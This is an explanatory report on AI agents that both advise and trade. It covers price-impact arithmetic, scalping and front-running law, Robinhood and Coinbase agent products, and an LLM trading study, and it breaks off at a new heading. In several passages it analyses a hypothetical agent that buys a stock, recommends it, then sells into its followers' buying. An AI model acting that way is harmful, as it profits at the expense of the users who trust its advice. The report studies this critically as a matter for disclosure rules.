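# AI agents that both act and advise: what should be disclosed, and when

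## What goes wrong when one system both acts and advises?

An AI agent is an AI system that can act, for example by placing a trade or paying for a purchase, as well as produce text. *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert) describes what brokers have told the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. It lists "conversational agents" and "trade execution agents" as separate types. Some products now do both jobs. Since late September 2026, the US broker Robinhood has offered its roughly 29 million customers agents that research investments and also trade, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026).

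A system that both acts and advises can buy a stock and then recommend it, or recommend it and then buy it. The recommendation may be worded identically in both cases, but different people end up with the money. This raises the question of whether such a system, or the firm behind it, should have to disclose its conflict of interest, publish its forecasts, or commit to a forecast before it acts. Human brokers, analysts and newsletter writers face the same conflict, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from the rules regulators wrote for them.

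### Acting, advising and moving a price

An agent acts when it trades, buys or otherwise commits resources, and advises when it tells someone else what to do or what will happen. A forecast alone can work as advice, since "this share is worth $12" gives anyone who can buy it at $10 a reason to do so. The deployer is the firm that offers the agent to users and controls how it runs. It may be a different company from the developer, which trained the underlying model. A position is a holding that gains or loses value as a price changes or an event unfolds. Someone who owns a share has a position that gains when the price rises. A trader can also take a short position, which gains when the price falls, by selling borrowed shares, and close ("cover") it by buying them back.

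Acting and advising interfere with each other because of price impact, the change in price that an order causes. *Price Impact* (Bouchaud, 2009) explains that a trader's second purchase costs more on average than the first, because the first pushed the price up. It gives three possible reasons why buying and rising prices go together. Traders may be good at buying just before a rise, their orders may reveal private information to which other traders respond, or extra buying may mechanically lift the price even when none of the buyers has any information. The mechanical explanation is a problem for people who follow an agent's advice, because a price rise after a recommendation looks like confirmation but may only be the result of other followers buying.

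### The 20,000-share example

Suppose a stock trades at $10, and every 10,000 shares of buying raises the price by $0.10. An agent estimates that the stock is worth $12. It will buy 20,000 shares for its deployer and tell its users to buy. The users who follow the advice will buy 100,000 shares in total. The advice is honest in the sense that users get the same estimate the agent trades on.

If the agent buys before publishing its recommendation, its order raises the price from $10.00 to $10.20, and it pays an average of $10.10 a share. The followers then raise the price to $11.20 and pay an average of $10.70. If the agent publishes first, the followers raise the price from $10.00 to $11.00 and pay an average of $10.50. The agent then raises the price to $11.20 and pays an average of $11.10.

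The price ends at $11.20 and the sellers collect $1,272,000 in total whether the agent buys before or after its followers. The order changes only how the buyers split that total. By going first, the agent saves $1.00 on each of its 20,000 shares and the followers pay an extra $0.20 on each of their 100,000 shares, which transfers $20,000 from the followers to the agent. In general, the transfer equals the price rise per share bought, times the agent's shares, times the followers' shares (here $0.00001 × 20,000 × 100,000), so an agent with twice the audience gains twice as much from the same purchase.

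The table gives each side's eventual profit or loss if the stock proves to be worth $12, as the agent estimated, and if it is worth only $10. The last row covers an agent that sells right after the followers buy.

| Order of events | Agent, worth $12 | Followers, worth $12 | Agent, worth $10 | Followers, worth $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, then advise | +$38,000 | +$130,000 | −$2,000 | −$70,000 |
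| Advise, then act | +$18,000 | +$150,000 | −$22,000 | −$50,000 |
| Act, advise, then sell | +$20,000 | +$130,000 | +$20,000 | −$70,000 |

The difference between the first two rows is a $20,000 transfer from the followers to the agent, whether the stock is worth $12 or $10. This transfer happens even if the agent's advice is correct and honest. At values in between, the order of purchases can also determine whether followers profit from good advice. If the stock proves to be worth $10.60, the recommendation to buy at $10 was sound, but followers would gain $10,000 if they bought first and lose $10,000 if they bought second.

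A serious reply is that the followers may still be better off than they would have been without the advice. If the stock is worth $12, they make $130,000 even when the agent buys first, and without the advice they would have made nothing. Suppose also that the agent's research cost the deployer $25,000. The deployer would make $38,000 before that cost if the agent acted first, but only $18,000 if it advised first, so a rule that forced the agent to go last might leave the followers with no advice at all. This reply works when the advice is right by a wide margin. It is weak if the stock is worth $10.60, and it fails if the stock is worth $10, because then the recommendation was a mistake and acting first made it more expensive for everyone except the agent.

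### Selling into the rise

The last row of the table shows a different kind of problem, because the agent's profit depends only on whether people follow its advice, not on what the stock is worth. The agent buys 20,000 shares at an average of $10.10, recommends the stock, and sells once the followers' buying has raised the price to $11.20. Its sales push the price back down to $11.00, so it receives $11.10 on average and makes $20,000 at once. The followers pay $10.70 a share instead of the $10.50 they would have paid had the agent never traded, which again costs them $20,000 in total. A deployer that tuned its agent for trading profit would therefore reward persuasive recommendations, whether or not they were sound.

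An agent confident in its $12 estimate would do better to hold, since holding earns $38,000 if the estimate is right. If the only possible values are $12 and $10, holding beats selling at $11.10 only if the chance of $12 is above 55%. A quick sale is therefore some evidence about the agent's real estimate, though a trader may also sell to free up cash or limit risk. Followers would want to know about the sale before they bought.

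Scalping means trading first, then recommending the same trade to others and profiting from the price move they cause. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014) treats it as market manipulation to take a position in an asset, voice an opinion about it in the media and then profit from the opinion's effect on the price, unless the speaker discloses the conflict to the public at the same time. Sincerity is not a defence in the United States either, where the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc* (1963) concerned an adviser that claimed to believe its own recommendations.

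Two recent cases against people follow the same sequence. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that Steven Gallagher urged his Twitter followers to buy stocks he secretly held, then sold them while still recommending them. A jury found him liable for fraud on all 31 stocks at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Penny Stock Promoter 'Alexander Delarge' Liable to SEC for Fraud* (2025). In June 2026 another jury convicted the short seller Andrew Left. He built positions before he published, entered orders in advance to trade against his own recommendations, and closed out quickly, according to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*. Both cases concerned what the men hid or misstated about their own positions and intentions, not whether they were wrong about the stocks, as the New York Law Journal's *Your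 Word Is Your Bond* points out. Left is an imperfect parallel for an honest agent because he also made false statements. He told readers he would stay in one stock until it reached $65 but, the SEC alleged, began selling at $28.

Front-running, which is closely related to scalping, means trading ahead of another party's order that one knows is coming. FINRA's *5270. Front Running of Block Transactions* forbids brokers to trade on non-public knowledge of an imminent block transaction, which generally means 10,000 shares or more. A front-runner trades ahead of an order that someone was going to place anyway, whereas a scalper's own advice creates the orders. The two are fairly easy to tell apart with human advisers, because the client decides whether to trade after hearing the advice. The distinction is less clear when an agent both advises its users and places their orders. If users have told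 it to buy whatever it recommends, and their orders will total 100,000 shares, the agent can know that total before it publishes a recommendation. Buying ahead of those orders looks much more like front-running.

### How far the price assumption holds

The arithmetic assumes that price impact is linear (twice the shares, twice the move) and lasting (the price does not drift back). According to *Price manipulation in a market impact model with dark pool* (2012), models usually take lasting impact to be linear because linearity rules out price manipulation, in which a trader profits merely by buying shares and selling them again. In the example, an agent with no followers that bought 20,000 shares and then sold them would push the price up to $10.20 and back to $10.00, paying and receiving an average of $10.10 a share. It would make no profit, so the whole $20,000 in the selling case comes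 from the effect of the advice.

Bouchaud reports that measured impact in real markets is neither linear nor permanent, and that a linear, lasting model may make sense only after averaging over a period of days. Maitrier and Bouchaud (2025), in *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility*, start from the finding that the average impact of a large order grows with the square root of its size and fades once the order is complete. Under that rule, an order one-fifth as large as another moves the price about 45% as far, instead of 20%, so a small early purchase by the agent would cost followers more than the linear sum suggests. However, prices do move roughly in proportion to the excess of buying over selling across a whole market, and many separate followers resemble that combined flow more than they resemble one large order.

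The fading of the price impact matters more than its curvature. If the agent published its advice seconds after buying, nearly all of its $0.20 would remain in the price that followers pay, but less would remain if it had bought a week earlier. Fading does not protect followers from an agent that sells quickly, because it sells while their buying is still keeping the price up, and they hold the shares as the price falls back. The $20,000 figure is thus an illustration, but the direction of the transfer stays the same as long as the second group buys before the first group's impact has gone.

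### Whose money is at stake

In the example, the agent trades for its deployer, and the firm gains when the users lose. Rules for human advisers are mostly written with this conflict in mind.

The agent may instead trade with the money of the user it is advising. If it buys 20,000 shares for a customer and then tells the same customer that the stock is a good one, it hasn't traded ahead of anyone, and the concern is whether the deployer earns a fee on each trade. But if the customer has the agent post its recommendation online after buying, the customer is in the scalper's position and strangers are the ones following the advice.

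The hardest arrangement is one in which the same agent serves many users and one user's gain is another's loss. Suppose the 120,000 shares belong to six equal groups of customers, the deployer owns none, and the agent handles the groups in turn. The first group pays an average of $10.10 a share and the last pays $11.10, so the last group pays $20,000 more after receiving the same advice. The deployer could truthfully announce that it has no position in the stock, but that would give the sixth group no useful information. Pooling the orders would remove the difference, because everyone would pay $10.60 a share. FINRA's front-running rule already extends beyond the broker's own holdings to accounts that the broker manages at its discretion and to customers whom it has tipped off.

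### What an agent could disclose, and when

"Disclosure" can refer to four things, and in the example each would give a follower different information.

An interest is any stake in what the advised person does, such as a fee that the deployer earns when users trade. Disclosing it is the most general form of conflict disclosure. A position is more specific, such as the 20,000 shares the agent holds, bought at $10.10. An intended trade is one the agent plans to make, such as selling all 20,000 shares this afternoon. A forecast is the agent's estimate, in this case $12.

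In the first and last rows of the table, the agent holds the same 20,000 shares when it gives the advice, and only its intended trade differs. A follower who knows only the position cannot tell the two cases apart. Some short sellers now disclose their intended trades. Muddy Waters, which publishes critical reports on companies whose shares it has shorted, used to warn readers that it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its position. The warning now adds "possibly all", according to Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print*.

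A forecast can also change the probability of what it predicts, which is called performative prediction. In a simple case, the agent predicts that the price will reach $11.20 today, and its followers' buying makes the prediction come true, whatever the company is worth.

The agent can act before or after it advises, and the example gives prices for both. Advising first protects followers only if they have time to use the advice. An agent that publishes its advice at noon and buys a millisecond later has technically advised first, but it still pays $10.10 and its followers still pay $10.70.

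The remaining order is to commit and then act. In a forecast commitment, the agent records its forecast beforehand in a form nobody can change later. Making the commitment public amounts to advising first, with a permanent record. Pre-trade disclosure does the same for an intended trade. For example, the agent announces that it will buy 20,000 shares at three o'clock, and anyone can buy before then. A sealed commitment keeps the content hidden until a set time, after which anyone can check it. Sealing the $12 estimate would let followers confirm afterwards that the agent had traded on the number it gave them. It would not get them a better price, because the agent could still buy its 20,000 shares before advising them, and they would still pay $10.70.

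## Which AI systems already act and advise?

In the 20,000-share example, the agent trades for its deployer. Most of the agents that firms offered to the public in 2026 spend the user's money, and the deployer earns something when the user trades or buys. This is safer in some ways, but how much safer depends on who approves an order, what the deployer earns from it, and what the deployer owns.

### Robinhood

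On May 27, 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents from other companies to its trading system. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an AI model operate other software as well as answer questions. The customer opens a separate account, puts money into it and links an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. According to Robinhood (2026), the agent could trade only shares at first, and only with the money in that account. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. Agents can now trade options and crypto as well, according to Finder, a comparison site that earns money from firms it features.

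Customers decide whether an agent needs their approval to trade. An agent may preview an order before placing it, but Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns that an agent told to act without asking can trade without confirmation. Finder reports that the setting requiring outside agents to wait for approval is not yet available to every customer.

It isn't obvious who the deployer is in this arrangement, because Robinhood runs the account, another company usually runs the agent, and the customer writes the instructions. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents and that the customer bears the risk of every order. Its disclosures therefore cover the chance that an agent makes mistakes, but not any stake the agent's provider might have in what the agent recommends.

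An outside agent can also read much more than it can trade. It sees the positions, balances, order history and watchlists in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts. Once those data reach the agent's provider, Robinhood's terms leave their use to the provider's own terms. A provider with thousands of such customers could learn what they hold and, from their conversations, what they are about to buy, which is the information it would need to trade ahead of them.

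In September Robinhood added agents inside its own app, where it is plainly the deployer. Roberts watched a demonstration in which a customer could choose OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol, or Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and type an instruction such as "Buy $200 of Ford stock". The money again sits in a separate account. Trade approvals are on by default, though the customer can switch them off. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's customers would have the agents that week, but Robinhood (2026) promised them "soon" to eligible US customers. The company also announced Loops, which are standing instructions to check the market on a schedule and trade when certain conditions hold. Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed Loops as coming soon at the end of October.

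About 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents by late September. Finder, citing Robinhood, later put the number at about 200,000, with more than $1.6 billion in trades, or roughly $8,000 per account. Robinhood says agents use its tools nearly 30 million times a day, which is about 200 times per account. Roberts wrote that agents were "transacting" that often, but most of these uses are probably requests for quotes and balances. Of the ten tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* in June, seven look something up, one simulates an order, and only two place or cancel one.

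Trading on that scale could move the price of a small company, though it will not move the price of Ford. One of Robinhood's sample instructions for an agent is to find "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". If many customers gave that instruction to the same model in the same week, they might well get overlapping lists, and later buyers would pay more because earlier purchases had raised the prices.

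Robinhood earns more when its customers trade more. According to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Sets Revenue Record as Third-Quarter Profit Falls 14%* (2026), transactions brought in $867 million of its $1.424 billion revenue in the third quarter, or about 61%. Options accounted for $399 million of that and shares for $121 million. Customers pay no commission on shares, but the trading firms that fill their orders pay Robinhood. An agent that trades every day is worth more to the company than one that buys and holds an index fund, whether or not anyone intended that when designing it. Customers also pay for the model by the amount of text it processes, except for GPT-6 Luna, which is free until the end of the year.

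Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* is unusually explicit about disclosure. It bound employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, and the customer terms may differ. Testers could set up automations that ran as often as once a minute. Those who switched off approvals accepted that they might not see quotes, disclosures or confirmations when a trade happened, "whether or not its display or delivery is required by law", though they could look the information up in their accounts later. This is a problem for any rule that puts a conflict disclosure on the screen just before a purchase, because a customer who has handed over the decision is not looking at the screen. The disclosure would have to appear when the customer sets up the strategy, or else go to the agent.

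### Coinbase

Coinbase, the US crypto exchange, keeps advising and acting further apart. Its chat service, Coinbase Advisor, uses a large language model (LLM). The company behind it, Coinbase Advisors, is a registered investment adviser. Robinhood, by contrast, says that hosting an agent is not giving advice.

Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), the short summary that US advisers must give retail clients, says that the service covers digital assets, shares and derivatives, and that the client alone is responsible for carrying out the advice. Coinbase Advisors does not monitor the client's account, though it periodically reviews the model's outputs. It charges no advisory fee but may receive a share of the revenue that affiliated exchanges and brokers earn when the client trades. The form discloses that this gives the firm an incentive to encourage clients to use those affiliates, and that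 the same incentive applies to the affiliate that stores clients' digital assets.

This is an ordinary conflict disclosure, and it is fairly clear. A client learns that the adviser may earn something if she trades, but not whether that is a few cents or a few hundred dollars, or whether one recommendation would earn the adviser more than another.

Coinbase's product page describes Advisor as closer to an agent that acts. Advisor can help clients "build and execute" strategies and can point out opportunities unprompted, but the client must approve every action. The page and the form are consistent if this approval, which takes only a tap on a phone, counts as the client making the investment.

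The form's examples of conflicts cover trading venues and custody but not what Coinbase itself owns, and for the rest the form refers clients to a longer brochure. Blockworks' *Coinbase Refutes Claims It Tested Proprietary Trading* reports that Coinbase denied running a business that trades for profit with its own money, but said that it buys crypto "from time to time" for its treasury and operations. A firm that owns a coin gains when its clients push the price up, whatever its reason for owning it. Giving many clients similar advice about a thinly traded token could move its price, though one client's purchase of bitcoin does not move bitcoin's.

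Coinbase has been more direct with institutions. In a brokerage agreement for a Grayscale crypto fund (reproduced by Law Insider), it denies front-running but warns that it may know about clients' upcoming crypto transfers or trades. That warning would be just as useful to someone who takes advice from Advisor.

Since June 2026, Coinbase for Agents has also let customers connect their own agents. Roberts notes that the brokers eToro and Public allow the same. The arrangement resembles Robinhood's in May, in that the customer chooses the agent and the exchange supplies the market.

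### Shopping agents, and an agent with its own token

Agents that recommend and buy ordinary goods have a related conflict. Robinhood's May launch included a virtual credit card that an outside agent can use up to a limit the customer sets, and the customer can choose whether to approve each purchase. Amazon's Buy for Me and Alexa for Shopping also recommend products and buy them for the shopper. One order for a dog toy does not raise the price for the next buyer, so the conflict lies in which toy the agent picks and hardly depends on whether it bought the toy before or after recommending it to someone else. Amazon sells its own inventory alongside other merchants' goods, and a retailer with unsold goods gains from a recommendation much as the owner of a share does.

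The order of purchases also matters when goods are scarce. Robinhood's examples for the card include an agent that buys a coveted sneaker once it drops below $300 and one that books an exclusive restaurant as soon as a table opens. If a hundred customers of the same agent want the same table, the deployer decides who gets it by choosing whose request to send first. Truthfully telling them all that it has no stake in the restaurant would not help the ninety-nine who miss out.

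The crypto agent aixbt is closer to the newsletter writers and short sellers in the scalping cases. It posts public advice about crypto tokens on social media, and it has a token of its own. People who hold that token have a stake in the agent's popularity, so they may gain when a post attracts attention, even if the post turns out to be wrong about the tokens it discusses. Early access to aixbt's analysis would also let them buy before the public read the post. They would then be in the same position as the agent in the 20,000-share example, even if aixbt itself never traded. A disclosure limited to the agent's own positions would not cover these holders' interests.

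### How well language models trade

Followers of an agent that buys first may still profit if its advice is good enough, which was the previous section's defence of such an agent. This defence depends on the agent being able to forecast. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found no sign that six language models could forecast when they traded large US stocks on public information.

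Wang replayed three market periods: the rally of January to November 2026, the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the model received prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large companies and placed orders. The simulation filled them at the next morning's open and charged trading costs. Each run started with $100,000, could hold at most ten stocks and could not sell short. The six models, from four vendors, made 91 runs in all. Some runs showed real names and dates and others disguised them, because a model's training data may include what happened in 2020.

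The simulation also held back each headline until after the minute of its publication. This timing mattered when Wang tested a simple rule that buys on good earnings headlines and sells short on bad ones. The rule made 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by calendar date, as in many earlier tests. But some of those headlines had come out in the evening, after the closing price used for the trade. The rule lost about 0.07% per trade when the test used the headlines' true times and traded at the next open.

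To separate skill from the general movement of the market, Wang fitted each run's daily returns to this equation:

$$r_t - f_t = \alpha + \beta_1 M_t + \beta_2 S_t + \beta_3 G_t + \beta_4 W_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$r_t$ is the run's return on day $t$, $f_t$ is the return on Treasury bills, and $M_t$ is the market's return minus $f_t$. The other three terms are the extra returns of small companies, growth companies and recent winners, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The $\beta$ coefficients measure exposures that an investor could get without picking stocks. Alpha ($\alpha$) is the return left over after subtracting the return from those exposures.

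None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, but a single year of returns is too noisy for this to be strong evidence. A run's alpha had a typical standard error of 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would have needed to beat the return expected from its exposures by about 14 points for the result to be significant. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models' stock picking added nothing and may have lost money. In 2026 no model averaged more than 8.1%, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index returned 12.1% and a mechanical trend-following rule returned 19.0%.

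The models' individual decisions looked no better. Over the five days after each of 9,101 purchases and sales, their choices beat the index fund half the time. When Wang replaced each chosen stock with a random one from the same sector, the models' choices ranked on average at the 54th percentile of the random ones, where chance would give the 50th. The models also timed the market poorly in 2020, holding 69% of their money in stocks at the February peak and 14% at the March low.

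Remembering past stock movements does not seem to have helped the models much. Without being given any data, GPT-5.6 Luna could rank how stocks had moved in parts of 2022 quite accurately (a rank correlation of 0.69), but even the runs with real names and dates produced no significant alpha.

This result may not hold in other settings. Wang tested small and mid-sized models, not the strongest ones available, and none of the three that Roberts saw offered at Robinhood. The test also used large US companies, which are among the most closely studied assets in the world, and a model might find more to exploit in obscure tokens. The models had no private data and no trading style to follow. But the test closely matches the case of a customer who asks an app to pick well-known stocks from the news.

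The models were much better at following rules. When Wang added one line to the prompt asking for 30% cash in uncertain or falling markets, GPT-5.6 Luna's stock allocation fell by 30.3 percentage points, and it fell in all six paired runs. A deployer that writes the standing instructions for thousands of agents could presumably shift what all of them buy on the same day. It could profit from knowing about the shift in advance, even with no ability to forecast the market.

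### Profit without forecasting skill

Wang's agents traded against recorded prices, and nobody could act on their recommendations. An agent with followers has a second source of profit, which does not depend on forecasting.

In the 20,000-share example, an agent that bought, recommended and then sold at once made the same profit whatever the stock was worth, so it could have chosen the stock by drawing lots. Its own buying and selling move the price by equal and opposite amounts, which leaves it with the rise that its followers cause. Let $\lambda$ be the rise in price per share bought ($0.00001 in the example), $a$ the number of shares the agent buys and $F$ the number its followers buy. The agent makes $\lambda F$ on each share, and a total profit of

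$$\lambda a F$$

which is the $20,000 of the earlier example.

Trading costs only set a minimum size for the audience. If buying and selling a share costs $c$ in total, the agent profits whenever $F > c/\lambda$. Wang charged 0.05% for each order before some smaller adjustments, or about one cent to buy and sell a $10 share. At that cost, the agent profits once its followers buy a little over 1,000 shares.

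The agent's public record would also look good. The price was $10.20 when the recommendation appeared and $11.00 after the agent had sold. Anyone who scored the recommendation that evening would credit the agent with a gain of about 8%, all of which came from its followers' buying. A good live record is therefore poor evidence of forecasting skill if the forecaster has a large audience. A backtest like Wang's avoids this problem because recommendations can't change past prices.

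Followers who lose money may stop following, which limits an agent that advises the same customers every week. This limit protects people less on social media, where new readers keep arriving.

The followers may also be other AI agents. All five of Wang's models that traded more than a few times preferred stocks with favourable news, although favourable news had almost no correlation (0.004) with returns over the following week. When Wang removed the headlines for two of the models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, their total returns changed by only −0.3 percentage points on average, well within the noise. Robinhood's add-ons for its agents include an $8-a-month service that tracks "emerging narratives from social chatter" about US stocks. An agent whose posts appeared in such a feed might move other agents' orders without persuading any human reader. Wang's models read financial headlines,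 not social media posts, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

### What the deployers own

The table sorts the systems by whether the deployer has a position of its own in what the agent recommends.

| System | Whose money it spends | What the deployer gains from | Deployer's own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood's built-in agents | The customer's | Frequent trading | None in the ordinary case, but the company has some investments |
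| Outside agents at Robinhood or Coinbase | The customer's | Varies with the agent's provider; the broker or exchange gains from trading | Varies with the provider |
| Coinbase Advisor | The customer's | Possible share of affiliates' trading and custody revenue | Coinbase owns some crypto |
| Amazon's shopping agents | The shopper's | Sales | Inventory, for goods that Amazon sells itself |
| aixbt | None, when readers act on its posts themselves | Attention, through its own token | Its own token |

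Robinhood is the closest to a deployer with no financial stake in any particular stock, but its third-quarter profit included $67 million in unrealised losses, which EconoTimes attributes mainly to the falling value of Robinhood Ventures Fund I. If an agent recommended that fund, Robinhood would have the same conflict of interest as the deployer in the example.

Coinbase's conflict of interest is harder to assess, because its size depends on which coins the company holds and whether Advisor recommends them. A rule requiring deployers to disclose only their positions would cover Coinbase's treasury but not the $867 million that Robinhood earned in one quarter from its customers' trades.

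## When must a human adviser say that it traded first?

The leading American case on scalping, the Supreme Court's 1963 *Capital Gains* decision, concerned a monthly newsletter. Harry Schwarzmann's firm, Capital Gains Research Bureau, mailed it to about 5,000 subscribers, who paid $18 a year, and frequently to about 100,000 other people. In 1960 the firm also traded in the stocks it wrote about without telling any of its readers.

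The table follows the SEC's summary of the trades, which Justice Arthur Goldberg appended to the Court's opinion. The firm disputed some of the profit figures.

| Stock | Firm bought (1960) | Price | Report published | Firm sold | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Insurance | March 15 | $47.75–47.88 | March 18 | March 29 | $50.13 | $1,125 |
| United Fruit | May 13–20 | $21.25–22.13 | May 27 | June 6–10 | $23.63–24.50 | $10,725 |
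| Creole Petroleum | July 5 and 14 | $25.25–28.75 | July 15 | July 20–22 | $27.13–29.00 | $1,763 |
| Hart, Schaffner & Marx | August 8 | $23.00 | August 12 | August 18 and 22 | $24.88–25.25 | $837 |
| Frank G. Shattuck | October 11 (options to buy) | $16.83, including the option | October 14 | October 25 | $19.50–20.13 | $695 |
| Union Pacific | October 28 and 31 | $25.38–25.63 | November 1 | November 7 | $27.00 | $1,757 |
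| Chock Full o'Nuts (short position) | October 24, to cover | $62.00–62.50 | October 14 (critical) | October 14 | $68.75–69.00 | $2,772 |

This is the "act, advise, then sell" order from the 20,000-share example. The firm mostly recommended the shares for the long term, yet it closed all these positions within two weeks of publishing. It made about $19,700 in total, more than half from United Fruit.

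### The case for the newsletter

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 forbids an adviser to engage in any practice that "operates as a fraud or deceit" on a client. The SEC sought a preliminary injunction requiring the firm to disclose such trades in future reports. The trial judge refused because the SEC had shown neither an intent to injure clients nor any loss to them. A panel of the federal appeals court in New York agreed two to one in 1961, and the full court agreed five to four in 1962.

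His main argument was that the advice was honest. The SEC had not alleged that the reports contained false figures, that the stocks were bad, or that anyone had bribed the firm to praise them. It had not shown that any client lost money or even bought the stocks. Moore wrote in 1962 that Schwarzmann had, at most, profited from "the predictable market effect of his honest advice".

Even when the advice is sound, followers pay more if the adviser buys first, as in the 20,000-share example. In Schwarzmann's case that effect was probably small, since he last bought United Fruit a week before his report and much of the price impact may have faded by then. The more serious problem is how he chose what to recommend. Judge Clark, dissenting, observed that an adviser can build a plausible case for many respectable stocks. An adviser who trades on his readers' reaction has a reason to pick the one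 they will push up most, and he may still believe what he writes about it. Clark thought the SEC would find it almost impossible to prove that he didn't.

Moore also doubted that the newsletter could move prices. Union Pacific had 22 million shares outstanding, and his 1961 opinion compared any orders from Schwarzmann's readers to a grain of sand on a beach. This is hard to reconcile with his own later phrase about a "predictable market effect". Shares outstanding are also the wrong comparison, because most of a company's shares are not for sale on a given day, and an order's effect depends on how many shares people are trading that week. In the eleven days before the United Fruit report, an average of 5,955 shares changed hands daily. In the four days after it, the average was 13,150. That is about 29,000 extra shares, or fewer than six for each subscriber, so small orders from readers could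 have accounted for the increase. The firm's own 5,300 shares came to most of a normal day's trading. Moore called the idea that the newsletter moved prices "at variance with common sense", but these figures make it plausible. They don't prove that the report caused the rise, and the SEC chose which trades to put before the court.

He was on firmer ground when he asked what, exactly, the firm should have disclosed. A note that it owned some United Fruit would have told readers little, since thousands of people did. A note that it intended to sell within two weeks might have turned out false, because the decision would depend on what the market did. But the firm could have described its practice: it had bought 5,300 shares the week before, and it usually sold within two weeks of publishing. That would have been accurate whatever happened next. (An AI agent that follows a written selling rule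 would have even less reason to plead uncertainty.)

Moore's strongest argument was that the newsletter had not had fair warning. No rule mentioned scalping. When an adviser had earlier recommended bonds issued by an affiliated company without disclosing the affiliation, SEC officials told a congressional committee that this did not specifically violate the Act. In 1959 the SEC told Congress that it had always doubted how far the fraud provisions reached. Congress responded in 1960 by giving the SEC power to write rules on the subject, and Moore thought the SEC should have used that power before taking a small newsletter to court.

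### Why the Supreme Court required neither intent nor loss

The Supreme Court reversed by seven votes to one. The lower courts had borrowed their requirements from ordinary lawsuits for damages, in which someone who dealt at arm's length with a stranger wants money back. Goldberg reasoned that those requirements did not fit, partly because the SEC wanted an order about future conduct, and courts had long granted such orders on less proof than they needed to award damages. An adviser is also a fiduciary, with a legal duty to put the client's interest ahead of its own, and courts already expected fiduciaries to disclose all material facts without being asked.

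Intent was also a poor test because advisers may not know their own motives. In an SEC study done before Congress passed the Act, one leading adviser said that he would put the emphasis on subconscious motives. An adviser who expects to sell next week may sincerely come to like a stock that will jump by then. Goldberg wrote that the law was aimed at "conduct that tempts dishonor" as well as at dishonour itself, and that courts should not have to disentangle an adviser's motives. The client should be told about the trade so that she can judge for herself whether the adviser is serving his own interests as well as hers.

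This reasoning applies well to AI agents. A court would have trouble knowing where in a language model to look for an intent to deceive, but under the *Capital Gains* test it only has to examine what the adviser did and what the adviser left out.

Justice Harlan, the only dissenter, thought the trading profits were too small to suggest bias. They came to less than $20,000, while the firm took in about $570,000 a year from publishing. But that income included another newsletter with some 20,000 subscribers. This newsletter's 5,000 subscriptions, at $18 each, brought in $90,000 a year. Eight months of trading earned more than a fifth of that, and the United Fruit trade alone earned as much as nearly 600 subscriptions.

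Harlan's argument from the text is harder to answer. The Securities Act of 1933 specifically forbids obtaining money by leaving out material facts. When Congress wrote the 1940 Act, it copied the neighbouring clauses on fraud but dropped that one. Goldberg replied that by 1940 courts already treated such omissions as a kind of fraud, so Congress would have thought the clause unnecessary. Harlan pointed out that Goldberg could cite only one federal case from before 1940. Pritchard and Thompson (2018), in *Securities Law in the Sixties*, count *Capital Gains* among several decisions of the period in which the Court relied on a statute's purpose instead of simply applying its text. A court that reads statutes more literally might have sided with Harlan, but the decision is still the starting point for the law of scalping.

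### Disclosure, and no ban on trading

The Court did not forbid Schwarzmann to buy ahead of his readers or to sell to them afterwards, though separate rules can make advisers wait. Some advisers had told the SEC in the 1930s that any personal trading in clients' stocks was wrong, but Goldberg said the Court did not need to go that far. The firm did not have to list all its holdings either. The SEC's proposed order required it to disclose purchases "within a very short period" before a recommendation, the intention to sell soon afterwards, and the sale itself. The order treated short sales and options the same way.

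So the order covered the adviser's intended trade as well as its position. The adviser had to disclose both to clients in time to affect their decision, because a notice after the sale would have been useless to someone who had already bought.

The 1940 Act has a stricter rule for an adviser that sells its own shares directly to a client. The adviser must disclose this to the client in writing before the transaction is complete, and the client must consent. Schwarzmann sold on the stock exchange, so this rule did not apply to him, although his subscribers may well have bought some of his shares.

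### Publishers of impersonal advice

The Advisers Act covers people who sell advice through publications, but it excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court decided how far that exclusion goes. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC tried to stop him. All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Five held that his newsletters fell within the exclusion, and the other three relied on the constitutional protection of free speech.

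Under the majority's reading, a publication qualifies if it gives every reader the same impersonal advice, offers disinterested analysis rather than promotion, and appears regularly rather than being timed to market events. The publisher of a qualifying publication is not an investment adviser under the Act and does not owe readers the duty that Schwarzmann owed his.

This is hard to reconcile with *Capital Gains*, because Schwarzmann's newsletter was impersonal too. His firm was a registered adviser, and the 1963 opinion treated it as a fiduciary without discussing the exclusion. A newsletter writer who secretly trades on his recommendations today could claim the exclusion, and the SEC could answer that his analysis is not disinterested. That answer is plausible but circular, because the hidden trade would both create the duty to disclose and breach it. The writer might not learn which law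 applied to him until a court had decided that he was a scalper.

### People who are not advisers

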